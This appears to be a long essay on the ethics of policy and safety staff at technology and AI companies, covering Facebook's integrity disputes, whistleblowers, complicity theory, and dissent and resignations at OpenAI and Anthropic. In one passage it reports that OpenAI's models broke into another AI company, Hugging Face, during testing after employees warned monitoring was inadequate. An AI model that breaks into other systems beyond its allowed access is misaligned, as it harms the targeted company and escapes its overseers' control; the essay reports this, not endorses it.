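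The company had two reasons for some kind of review, but neither explains why the people who had to keep politicians happy should be able to block a change. Lindsey Shepard, who helped set up the review, said there was reasonable concern that engineers might let their own politics influence the platform. Guy Rosen, the vice-president for integrity, called the process a response to complaints that technology companies didn't anticipate how people would misuse their products (*Investments to Fight Polarization*, 2020).

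Tom Cunningham, the economist who later accused OpenAI of turning its researchers into advocates, made a similar complaint when he left Facebook. Cunningham (2020) told colleagues in *Political Influences on Content Policy* that the public policy team often blocked changes that could harm powerful politicians. He wanted a firewall between that team and content decisions. One colleague thought he was probably right but worried that following his advice could hasten the company's demise, since governments might retaliate. In September 2020, another memo reported that director-level employees wanted to formally exclude political considerations, according to The Irish Times' *Employees pleaded with Facebook to stop letting politicians bend rules*.

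### What happened to "Sparing Sharing"

In January 2017 Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system, took charge of integrity for Facebook's newsfeed, the stream of posts each user sees. Facebook's ranking system gave someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts more influence than someone who engaged with 15. These hyperactive accounts were far more partisan than average. Some were active for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested they were automated or run by people in shifts.

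Uribe's team proposed "Sparing Sharing", which would reduce the spread of posts that hyperactive users disproportionately favoured. It would have affected the far right and far left most and given moderate users more influence. Facebook's data scientists also thought it would help against spam and against manipulation of the kind Russia had attempted in 2016.

According to people who heard him, Kaplan objected that the change might hurt a Girl Scout troop whose members shared a lot of posts to sell cookies. Zuckerberg listened to both sides in a short meeting and told the team to go ahead but cut the penalty's weighting by 80%. He also asked them not to bring him something like that again. Uribe left within the year, frustrated that executives judged integrity changes by their effect on American politics.

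Kaplan told Horwitz and Seetharaman that he didn't remember the Girl Scout example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings. He said he was trying to bring discipline and rigour to the process. Rosen complained that the article relied on a few rejected ideas and ignored dozens of changes Facebook had made, including a 2018 decision to show people more posts from friends and family. That change is a poor example, because the same year European political parties told Facebook that its new ranking rewarded them for angry attacks on their opponents.

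Integrity staff won some of these arguments, at least in part. Facebook began to promote news that appealed to a broad range of users, and it penalised publishers that repeatedly shared false stories.

### The temporary election measures

The fullest account of what happened in 2020 is *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a 122-page draft by investigators for the congressional committee on the attack. The committee left it out of its final report (Hendrix, 2023), so the draft's conclusions are the investigators' own, but it cites company documents for most of its details.

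Before the election, Facebook's civic integrity team developed 63 "break the glass" measures, emergency changes that slowed the spread of harmful posts. Zuckerberg was sceptical at first but was later persuaded. One measure stopped Facebook from recommending political groups to users. Among the political groups Facebook had recommended, 14.6% of views went to groups it later removed for breaking its rules, compared with 0.8% among other groups. Facebook eventually made this measure permanent, which is probably the team's clearest lasting success.

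A limit on group invitations did not last. In August 2020 staff warned Rosen that harmful political groups were growing faster than the company's systems could handle. Rosen wanted to slow their growth, but the proposal needed a contact on the policy team. Andy O'Connell, a senior policy manager, was doubtful because much of the content broke no written rule. He recalled that when 500 users had sent 70,000 invitations to groups that spread vaccine misinformation, the chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, had refused to limit the invitations.

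By mid-October Facebook had limited each user to 100 group invitations a day, down from a maximum that may have been as high as 2,250. On November 4 the limit stopped 400 people from sending more invitations to the first "Stop the Steal" group, which falsely claimed that Democrats were stealing the election. The group still gained about 361,000 members in less than a day, before Facebook removed it. On December 16 Facebook dropped the limit because the limit was slowing the growth of groups.

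Facebook restored the limit on group invitations after the January 6 attack, but in February its growth team "urgently" asked to remove all such restrictions on groups. An internal assessment found that lower limits had cut accepted invitations by 16% to 29% and had no statistically significant effect on the outcomes staff cared about most. Those findings are a fair reason to drop a restriction on ordinary users, but an average across all groups could hide a large effect on a few dangerous ones. In the Stop the Steal groups, 0.3% of members had sent 30% of the invitations.

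The table shows what happened to six of the measures.

| Measure | Before January 6, 2021 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stop recommending political groups | Kept | Permanent |
| Stop recommending groups less than 21 days old | Kept | Permanent |
| Limit group invitations | Removed December 16 | Restored, then reserved for emergencies |
| Freeze comments in groups with much hate speech or incitement | Removed December 1 | Restored, then removed January 29 |
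| Rank trustworthy news higher | Removed December 10 | Restored, then removed February 16 |
| Demote posts from users who repeatedly shared misinformation | Removed December 3 | Restored, then removed January 29 |

The investigators counted at least 34 measures that Facebook removed after the election. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported up to 22, based on an internal spreadsheet that may have covered different measures.

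Rosen (2021) wrote in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* that Facebook had turned some measures off gradually as warning signs faded and had kept many others until the inauguration. The company's own figures partly support this, because violent incitement had returned to its pre-election level by early December. But staff switched off three measures early by mistake, and the company decided that restoring them wasn't "worth the risk". Rosen called it absurd to blame the January 6 attack on how Facebook handled these measures. The president and cable television were spreading the same false claims, so nobody can say whether keeping the measures would have made a difference.

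### The end of the civic integrity team

Rosen announced the break-up of the civic integrity team on December 2, 2020, while Stop the Steal was still growing. Heath reported that about 300 people would join a larger organisation under Rosen. Facebook said it wanted to spread the team's methods through the rest of its integrity work. Managers had discussed the change since the summer, and the team's head, Samidh Chakrabarti, had commented on the plans, so it was not a sudden reaction to the election.

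But the team often clashed with the public policy team, which had final approval over its work. In a performance review, Rosen told Chakrabarti that meeting expectations would require "zero drama" with other teams, which Chakrabarti took as a warning against dissent. After the election, Chakrabarti proposed a group to study the many false claims about the result. Chakrabarti said Rosen refused because even studying the problem would create an "expectation for action". Users created 321 Stop the Steal groups by the end of November, and Facebook acted against 43 of them.

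More than 300 people worked on Facebook's election team in 2020, but by the 2022 midterms only about 60 focused mainly on elections, according to Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*. In January 2025 Kaplan, by then Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that Zuckerberg accepted Meta would now "catch less bad stuff".

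### Frances Haugen's documents

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 because someone close to her had become radicalised online. She led product work on political misinformation and later worked on counter-espionage. She then gave internal documents to the Wall Street Journal and filed complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to EPIC's *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021). In *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she told senators that the company consistently chose profit over safety, but Zuckerberg denied this. She asked them to give independent researchers full access to Facebook's data.

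Haugen's disclosures had quick effects. In September 2021, Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram after the newspaper published the company's research on teenagers. A group of states began investigating Instagram that November, and dozens of them sued in 2023. The European Union passed a law in 2022 that gives approved researchers access to data from the largest platforms. Haugen campaigned for it, but the European Commission had proposed it ten months before she went public.

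### Arturo Béjar's email

Arturo Béjar tried harder to persuade managers before he went public. He led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015 and reported to the chief technology officer. *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (Bejar, 2023) describes a tool his group built to help bullied teenagers. After the group redesigned it, the share of users aged 13 and 14 who completed its questions rose from 11% to 82%. When Béjar returned as a consultant in 2019, the tools for bullied teenagers were gone and nobody on the safety team knew about the earlier work.

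On October 5, 2021, the day Haugen testified, Béjar emailed Zuckerberg and other executives the results of an Instagram survey. Each week 51% of users had a bad experience, 1% of those reported it, and 2% of the people who reported it got the content removed. That is about one removal for every 5,000 users who had a bad experience. The figures show that Instagram's count of broken rules missed most of what upset people, but they don't measure how well it enforced its rules, because many of these experiences broke none. By a revised estimate, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Sandberg replied with sympathy, the head of Instagram asked for a meeting, and Zuckerberg didn't answer.

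Béjar testified to the Senate in November 2023, after government investigators had subpoenaed him about the emails. A week later senators demanded the executives' replies to his warning (Office of Senator Durbin, 2023). The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act in 2024, but the House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended. Instagram introduced restricted accounts for teenagers the same year. By then it also faced the states' lawsuits, so Béjar can claim only part of the credit.

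The states' case against Meta reached trial in August 2026. A judge refused to exclude a Meta whistleblower's testimony, calling the company's request a "Hail Mary" attempt to remove a strong witness (Law360, *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*). Ten days later she approved a $17.1 billion deal between Meta and 29 states over claims that the company had hidden harms to young people (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

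### Sarah Wynn-Williams's book

Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's director of global public policy until 2017, had the job that most resembled those of AI policy staff. *Meta Whisteblower Files Lawsuit, Accuses Company of ‘Coercive Surveillance’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that her book *Careless People*, published in March 2025, described a toxic workplace and alleged that Zuckerberg went to extraordinary lengths to please Chinese officials. Meta says that the book mixes old news with false accusations and that the company dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour.

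Meta went to an arbitrator, who barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company while the dispute continued. According to The News International's *Former Meta employees sues company, says it is trying to silence her* (2026), Meta is claiming $50,000 for each alleged breach of her non-disparagement agreement. Doctorow (2026), in *Zuckerberg's increasingly bizarre war on whistleblowers*, put the total demand at $111 million, which would mean 2,220 breaches at that rate.

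Wynn-Williams sued Meta in June 2026, arguing that it had violated her right to free speech. At a hearing in August, Meta replied that she had agreed to arbitration when she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. Meta's position is stronger than OpenAI's was in 2024, when OpenAI threatened to take back equity employees had already earned. Wynn-Williams testified to a Senate subcommittee in April 2025, but it is hard to identify a law or a change in Meta's conduct that followed from her book.

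Haugen and Béjar probably achieved more than Wynn-Williams because they had documents and survey results that investigators could check. She relied more on her memory of what happened in meetings, which Meta could deny. A policy employee's most important knowledge is often this kind of memory.

### Who safety staff answer to

Many integrity staff blamed Facebook's reporting lines. Alex Stamos, its former security chief, argued that a single organisation shouldn't be responsible for both the platform's rules and keeping governments happy. Chakrabarti also wanted to separate the two, but Rosen told him that a leader shouldn't talk that way. In September 2020 Sandberg's talking points for a staff meeting listed requests to break up the policy organisation among the topics to watch out for.

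The cases partly support them. Kaplan's team weakened Sparing Sharing for political reasons, and the growth team wanted to remove the limit on invitations because it slowed growth. Haugen emphasised profit, but the January 6 investigators wrote in Just Security that bold safety measures in 2020 met political resistance more often than openly financial resistance. Béjar got a lot done while he reported to the chief technology officer and regularly presented his work to Zuckerberg, and much less as a consultant. He also had more time and staff in his first job, so his reporting line can't explain all of the difference.

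Twitter is the best evidence that separate reporting lines are not enough. It kept content rules separate from government relations, but its leaders also feared political retaliation and ignored months of warnings from their safety policy team about violence. The head of trust and safety herself blocked a draft rule against coded calls for violence. At Facebook, former employees told the investigators that Zuckerberg was happy with Kaplan's work and that criticism of Kaplan drew attention away from Zuckerberg. A separate reporting line can get a safety proposal to the chief executive intact, but the chief executive can still reject it.

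AI companies could repeat Facebook's arrangement. Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, also made the comparison to Facebook when she resigned. Cunningham worked under a version of the arrangement twice, since OpenAI's economists ultimately answer to Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs. Policy analysts can't easily avoid it, because their department handles government relations. Safety researchers who report elsewhere can avoid it if they are allowed to send the chief executive their view of a bill without asking the policy team first.

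## Dual loyalty and responsibility for an employer's lobbying

A better reporting line can get an analyst's objection to the chief executive, who may still reject it. The analyst then has to decide whether to do the work anyway, such as writing a letter against an audit bill. Unlike lawyers, engineers and doctors, AI policy staff have no written professional rules for such conflicts, so they have to rely on general ethics and any limits they set themselves before taking the job.

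### What staff owe the company and the public

A policy employee owes the company confidentiality, because managers can't discuss a bill frankly if the analyst may repeat the discussion to a senator's aide. The employee also owes honest effort, so an analyst who agrees to write a letter shouldn't plant a weak argument in it for the bill's sponsor to notice. Once management has heard the objections and decided, staff normally carry out the decision, because the company couldn't make promises to legislators if every lobbyist pursued a private policy. US law imposes similar duties on employees but requires them to follow only lawful instructions.

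Policy staff, like everyone else, also have a duty to the public not to deceive people or help cause them serious harm. Some owe more because of what they have said. A person who joins OpenAI and tells friends and former colleagues that the aim is to reduce the risk of catastrophe invites them to trust that person, and perhaps to criticise the company less. They can fairly complain if the employee then quietly works against the laws they expected the employee to defend.

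The two sets of duties conflict less often than they may seem to. An analyst can think the company is wrong about a bill, say so internally, and then help argue the company's case, much as a civil servant carries out a minister's policy. Hard cases arise when the company's letter is misleading, or when the analyst believes that defeating the bill would make mass deaths much more likely.

### Lawyers, engineers and military doctors

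The table gives the usual American position for each occupation.

| Occupation | Whose interests come first | What the person can refuse | Who can back the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | The client's, within the law | Helping with crime or fraud, and usually work they find repugnant | Courts and state bars |
| Licensed engineer | The public's, on safety | Approving unsafe plans | State licensing boards |
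| Military doctor | The patient's, on medical matters | Acts against medical ethics | Medical boards, and to some extent military rules |
| AI policy employee | No agreed rule | Unlawful acts, and whatever else a manager allows | No professional body |

Lobbyists most resemble lawyers, since both argue for someone else. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, the client chooses the aims, and representing a client doesn't mean endorsing the client's views. A lobbyist who disagrees with an employer's letter could use the same excuse. But a trial lawyer usually faces an opposing lawyer and a judge, who can expose a bad argument. The excuse is weaker in a legislature, because a committee aide who meets OpenAI's lobbyist may hear from nobody on the other side before the vote.

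The National Society of Professional Engineers tells its members to put public safety first. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in a way that endangers life, the engineer must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. An AI policy analyst might want the same rule but would probably find it harder to apply, because engineers can usually calculate the load on a particular bridge. Most engineers in American industry, including nearly all software engineers, also work without a licence, so no licensing board can discipline them.

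Military doctors have a dual loyalty in the most literal sense, because a commanding officer can give them orders. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, forbids compelling medical staff to act against medical ethics. Unlike a doctor, who has an identifiable patient, a policy analyst serves a public that includes both people who fear AI and people who might live longer if it cures a disease sooner.

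Licensing makes it easier for professionals to refuse improper requests. A lawyer can tell a client that signing a false statement could end their career, and the client gains little by hiring another lawyer, who is subject to the same rule. A policy analyst can appeal only to conscience, and the manager can give the letter to another analyst. But licensing boards don't always act. Boards in New York and Ohio declined to discipline psychologists whom critics accused over interrogations at Guantánamo Bay.

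California forbids lobbyists from deceiving legislators about material facts concerning a bill. That rule gives an employee good grounds to refuse to lie, but no grounds to refuse to write a one-sided letter that is accurate.

### Contributing, condoning and being associated

After Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, gave a medical talk in a poor, war-torn country, a young soldier asked her whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, then wondered whether her advice had made her complicit in what he did next. Slim's (2013) review of *On Complicity and Compromise* describes how the question led her to write the book with the philosopher Robert Goodin. The difficulty is that the same advice can reduce a harm and help the person causing it. An analyst who softens a letter that the company shouldn't send faces a far milder version of this problem.

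Lepora and Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that people are complicit if they knowingly contribute to someone else's wrong, even if they don't share the wrongdoer's aims. Their *On complicity and compromise: a précis* (2017) distinguishes complicity from joining in the wrong, which makes each participant a principal who bears full responsibility. It also distinguishes complicity from involvement that has no effect on the wrong, such as pardoning something wholly in the past.

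*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book's framework, lists four kinds of involvement that may have no effect: tacitly assenting to a wrong, forgiving it, keeping company with the wrongdoer, and merely being nearby. Any of them becomes complicity if it helps the wrong happen. If criminals commit another crime because they know a witness won't report them, the witness has contributed to that crime.

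Blame also comes in degrees, which the framework expresses as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether people act voluntarily and know both that they are contributing and that the act is wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit but blameless, because the teller's responsibility is zero. Contribution depends on how essential the act is, how directly it leads to the harm, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether the person made the plan or only followed it. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula separates questions that people tend to treat as one.

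It also shows that complicity requires a wrong. A company that opposes a bill in good faith can be mistaken without doing anything wrong, and people who wanted AI to be safe disagreed about SB 1047. Suppose instead that the company's letter says no outsider could carry out the audit, and management knows from its own testing team that this is false. The company would then be deceiving legislators, which is wrong whether or not the bill is good.

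An analyst who supports the bill and knowingly drafts this letter contributes directly, with few steps between the draft and the senator who reads it. The analyst is a principal if they suggested the false claim, and complicit if they only followed instructions. The framework treats an engineer whose employer threatens dismissal much like the bank teller, as someone who goes along with another person's plan. But a well-paid analyst who could find another job is under far less pressure than a teller held at gunpoint. A colleague would probably have written the letter if the analyst had refused, which makes the analyst's contribution less essential, but they still contributed.

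Now suppose a different colleague writes the letter, and the analyst knows about the false claim but stays silent. If management would have ignored any objection, the silence reflects badly on the analyst but doesn't contribute to the letter. If the lobbyist tells executives that "the safety people had no problem with it", the silence does contribute. The analyst usually can't tell in advance whether silence will matter, which is a good reason to object at least once in writing. Telling the lobbyist afterwards that every company exaggerates would condone the letter. That can't affect a letter already sent, but it may make it easier for the lobbyist to write another.

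In the last case, the lobbyist assures a senator that the company's objections must be serious because a famous safety researcher works there. If the researcher knows nothing about this, they lend the company cover but bear no blame, even if the senator believes the false claim because of them. If they find out and let the lobbyist continue, they contribute knowingly. They can stop contributing more easily than the drafter can, by telling the lobbyist not to use their name.

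Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, argues that contributing to another person's wrong is always blameworthy. Lepora and Goodin accept that contributing remains wrong in itself but think it "might nonetheless be the right thing to do" if there is no other way to achieve a greater good. Their view suits policy work better, because an employee who resigned over every misleading sentence would soon have no influence on the important ones. But it is easier to abuse, because an employee can always say the greater good will come in some later argument. Slim notes that Lepora and Goodin set the threshold for complicity low so that people will recognise early that they have "a case to answer". An analyst who writes the letter should therefore be able to name the good they expect in return, and check a year later whether it happened.

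### George the chemist

The analyst may answer that a less scrupulous colleague would have written a worse letter. A well-known case from the British philosopher Bernard Williams's essay "A Critique of Utilitarianism" tests this defence. George is a newly qualified chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the post will go to someone who will pursue the research more zealously.

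Utilitarians, who judge an act by the total well-being it produces, would tell George to accept the job and would think the answer obvious. Williams objects that this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. A utilitarian could call George squeamish. Williams replies that to accept this criticism, George would have to look at his own moral feelings from a utilitarian point of view, which is what is in dispute.

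The case is hardest for employees who think nobody should be building the most powerful AI systems, because the company's whole enterprise conflicts with their convictions, just as the laboratory's work conflicts with George's. An analyst who believes in the company but dislikes one letter gives up much less by staying.

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) gives a largely consequentialist reply. He grants for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, but thinks many controversial careers are different. He imagines an engineer who joins a petrochemical company to fund charities. If the engineer causes no more pollution than the next candidate would have, he argues, nobody is worse off, and well-informed victims of climate change would want the engineer to take the job.

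MacAskill answers the worry about integrity in a similar way. He argues that someone who refuses to work for an oil company because they want to protect the climate has misunderstood their own commitment if the job would help them protect it. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to support Karl Marx, and he thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have. MacAskill also cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis to save 1,200 Jews and deliberately ran them less efficiently than another manager would have.

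Schindler's example shows why "someone worse would do it" is an awkward defence for policy staff. He reduced the harm partly by doing his job badly, and George would do the same by working with less zeal. A policy analyst who deliberately writes weak letters breaks the duty of honest effort, but one who works honestly may write a more persuasive letter than the unscrupulous colleague would have. The defence is therefore good only if the analyst can reduce the harm openly, for instance by persuading the manager to delete the false claim. It is also weaker where a professional rule binds every possible replacement, which is another reason for policy staff to want such a rule.

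Comparing the candidate with a single replacement is too simple. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that each replacement leaves a job that someone else then fills. If the candidate turns down the company, it might hire an aide from the office of the senator sponsoring the audit bill, who would then need a new one. By accepting, the candidate may keep a good aide in that office, a benefit neither of them will notice. The chain of replacements could equally make accepting worse.

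MacAskill's later article, *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* (2017), is more cautious. It argues that taking a job that directly causes significant harm is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harm. Whether that applies to an AI lobbyist depends on how much harm the lobbying does, which the two sides dispute.

### Speaking for the company

A lobbyist can honestly present a view they don't hold. A lobbyist who disagrees with Anthropic about an audit can truthfully tell a senator "Anthropic thinks the audit would cost too much" if that is the company's view, and the senator knows who pays the lobbyist. Saying "I think it would cost too much" would be a lie. If the senator asks for the lobbyist's own opinion, the lobbyist may decline to give it, but should also decline when they agree with the company. Otherwise, declining would reveal that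 they disagree.

Expert testimony is different, because the listener relies on the speaker's own judgement. Suppose the senator asks whether an outside auditor could repeat the company's tests, and the analyst knows that one could. The analyst might say, "Yes, but the company thinks it would take too long", which is honest and still presents the company's case. If the analyst can't answer factual questions truthfully, the company should send someone else, and the analyst should refuse to go.

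Other professions keep the two roles apart. The bar association's rules generally prohibit lawyers from arguing a case at trial if they are also likely to be a necessary witness, partly because jurors might confuse argument with evidence. The rules also require lawyers who appear before a legislature for a client to say so. The engineering society's code tells engineers to identify any interested party that is paying for their technical statements.

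These labels help less when the speaker is well known for caring about safety. The company may have sent that person because a senator will hear their argument as expert judgement, whatever they say at the start of the meeting. They have more reason than an ordinary lobbyist to add, "I'm giving you the company's position, and experts outside it disagree."

Researchers can separate their own views from their employer's more easily than lobbyists can, because a lobbyist can't start speaking in a personal capacity halfway through a meeting that the company arranged. Fortune (2026) reported that Samuel Marks of Anthropic said he was posting in a personal capacity before he wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

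Staff can also mislead people by staying silent about their concerns. In an online discussion, a critic argued that when safety researchers who privately fear catastrophe give cheerful technical interviews, they leave the false impression that scientists have the danger under control. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that audiences should assume anyone who speaks publicly for a large company isn't fully speaking their mind, but conceded that some listeners might still draw wrong conclusions. Policy staff speak to both senators who meet lobbyists every day and people who hear one podcast, and it is reasonable to expect the senators to make that assumption but much less reasonable to expect it of the podcast listeners.

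### How loyalty drifts

In the first year, an analyst might refuse to call the audit "unworkable" and call it "difficult" instead. In the second year, they write "impractical". By the third, "unworkable" seems a fair summary of what the company has said all along. Because each change is small, the analyst may notice the drift only by rereading the first letter.

80,000 Hours warns that staff at an AI company are selected for their belief in its decisions, so someone who listens only to them will get a biased picture, even if they are all honest. The job may also change. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for other ones. An analyst who joined to study audits but spends most of the week on data-centre permits should ask whether their reasons for joining still apply.

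MacAskill suggests that people who fear corruption by their colleagues should announce their intentions widely, so that backing out would be embarrassing. He was writing about people who promise to donate their salaries, and others can check whether they donate. A promise to argue for strict AI laws inside a company is much harder to check, because the arguments are confidential. Fear of embarrassment can also stop people from changing their minds for good reasons, such as evidence that a kind of audit doesn't work.

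### Limits written in advance

A private list of conditions for quitting avoids some of these problems. One Anthropic employee described writing such a list before joining in 2021 and adding to it as new issues arose. The employee would leave if, for example, the company abolished its Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement, seriously or wilfully violated its scaling policy, or if the employee stopped trusting its leaders' integrity. Some conditions were firm and others called for judgement. The employee also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay.

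The limit about the scaling policy proved weak when Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. A critic asked what could ever count as a violation if the company could change the policy when it became too burdensome. A limit works better if it refers to conduct, or to the policy as it stood on a particular date. For example, "I will not tell a legislator something I know to be false" is easy to apply, but "I will leave if the company stops taking safety seriously" is almost useless, because someone whose standards have drifted will always think the company still takes safety seriously.

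Policy staff's limits also need to cover repeated rejection of their advice. An analyst could decide in advance to reconsider the job if management rejects their advice on three important bills in a row. The number is arbitrary, but without one the next bill will always seem worth waiting for. An analyst whose limit is crossed could ask for different work or refuse to present one position, rather than resign at once.

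An outside adviser can keep a copy of the list and ask about it once a year. The adviser should have no financial stake in the company and be willing to ask a friend unwelcome questions. Confidentiality limits what the two can discuss, but the adviser can read the company's published letters and ask whether the analyst would have signed them when they joined. Lawyers can often get more help, because many state bars run confidential ethics hotlines. A university or nonprofit could set up a similar hotline for AI policy staff, with lawyers who know what an employee may safely disclose. It couldn't protect anyone's job, but an analyst asked to write a misleading letter could get an outside opinion before the deadline.

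## Speaking out, resigning and being dismissed

An analyst who takes outside advice and still thinks a letter is misleading can object again, tell someone outside the company, or quit. The economist Albert Hirschman studied this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how customers, members and employees respond when an organisation gets worse. He called objecting from within "voice" and leaving "exit".

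### How the threat to leave affects objections

Hirschman argued that managers take complaints more seriously when they think the person complaining might leave. The threat has to be believable, and the departure has to hurt the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dropping its objection to the audit bill would cost the company $500,000. If replacing a policy analyst costs $300,000, management will let the analyst go, even if it is certain the analyst would quit. If replacing a leading researcher costs $20 million, management should give way once it sees more than a 2.5% chance that the researcher will quit over the bill. Replacing ten analysts who would leave together would cost $3 million, so a 17% chance of their quitting would be enough for management to give way.

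Once employees resign, they can no longer threaten to. Hirschman also noticed that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, even though they would have complained the hardest. Suppose management reconsiders a letter whenever at least six of its ten analysts object, and seven usually object to a bad one. If the two most worried analysts resign and their replacements have no strong views, the next bad letter will draw only five objections, too few to make management reconsider.

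Hirschman also explained why people stay too long. A customer who stops buying a bad product is rid of it, but someone who quits a company that might cause a catastrophe still has to live with the danger. The worse the company gets, the more the employee may feel that leaving would remove the last restraint on it. His example was the officials in President Johnson's administration who opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official doubters, which eased everyone's conscience and made their objections easy to predict and ignore. A safety-motivated analyst is in much the same position if executives consult them on every letter but never take their advice.

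### From a memo to a public resignation

Objecting internally is the easiest step, and staff who do it can still speak out publicly or resign later. An objection can also be useful after it fails. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter in which members of Congress say that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the company's models broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. The employees said OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly to ship the models on time. The warning didn't prevent the breach, but it later let Congress ask who had known about the problem.

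Employees can also dissent in public while keeping their jobs. A senator can learn from this that the company's experts disagree, but the employee usually has to rely on facts that are already public. In a protected disclosure, an employee can give confidential evidence to an official or manager designated by a whistleblower law.

Leaving quietly ends whatever cover the employee's presence gave the company, but outsiders don't learn why the person left. An employee who leaves publicly tells them why, but loses future access and perhaps some friendships. Employees don't have to try these steps in order, and someone with evidence of an imminent disaster shouldn't spend three months writing memos before doing more.

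### Employees who dissented and stayed

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*). The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much because those laws mostly cover illegal acts, and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

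The signatories asked AI companies for four promises. Companies would stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and would create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Staff could criticise their company openly as long as they protected trade secrets, and companies would not punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after the other channels had failed. The last promise was the most ambitious, because it would let an employee decide when those channels had failed.

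The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). That only partly answered the request, since a company hotline doesn't reach a regulator and the committee included members of OpenAI's own board.

CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a commentary from a machine-safety centre at Northwestern University, criticised the signatories for dwelling on the agreements they had signed instead of the dangers of AI. The complaint is fair in that the letter described no particular danger, but people who think a contract forbids them to describe one have good reason to start with the contract. The letter's practical effect is hard to isolate because OpenAI had dropped its standard non-disparagement clause twelve days earlier.

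Joshua Achiam's dissent in October 2025 had more to do with lobbying. Nathan Calvin, by then a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena from OpenAI to his home while Encode was campaigning for SB 53. OpenAI wanted his private messages, including some with legislators. The company had sent similar demands to other advocacy groups as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, defended them as a way to find out who was funding groups that had taken Musk's side. Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, replied publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so possibly put his whole career at risk. He warned that OpenAI must not become a frightening power instead of a virtuous one.

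Achiam didn't lose his job. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI withdrew a subpoena because of him, but he had told campaigners and legislators, as a senior employee, that their complaint was reasonable. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded his team and made him its chief futurist. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* had described a common pattern in which a technology company slowly cuts a safety team's funding, some of the team speak out, and the company then disbands the team in a reorganisation. Achiam's case resembles the end of this pattern, but the reorganisation came four months after his post, and no evidence connects the two.

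Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks went further in September 2026, when they publicly supported Jacob Coxon after he resigned from Anthropic. Hubinger wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe and wasn't clearly on track to get one, as Nolan reported. Marks added that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

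*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". This suggests that an Anthropic employee can warn of extinction without much risk, but it doesn't show that an employee could safely attack one of the company's letters to a legislator. Amodei also published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building, so management accepted the warning but rejected the conclusion Coxon drew from it. Like the petition to pace AI development, the staff's frankness could give the company some cover.

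### Three public resignations in 2026

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned in February and explained why in a New York Times essay. OpenAI had just begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Hitzig feared that advertising would give the company a growing incentive to exploit what people confide to a chatbot, though she didn't object to all advertising. She had joined to help the company anticipate such problems and thought it had stopped asking about them.

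Coxon had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic for three years and was not policy staff. His post probably dates from Tuesday, September 8. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives Tuesday and paddo gives the evening of September 8, but Nolan dates the post to a Monday.

Coxon said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were still "locked in a race to get there first". If so, hiring people who fear catastrophe has done less to slow Anthropic than their supporters would hope. But Coxon saw research more closely than lobbying, and he didn't claim that concerned staff had never improved the company's position on a bill.

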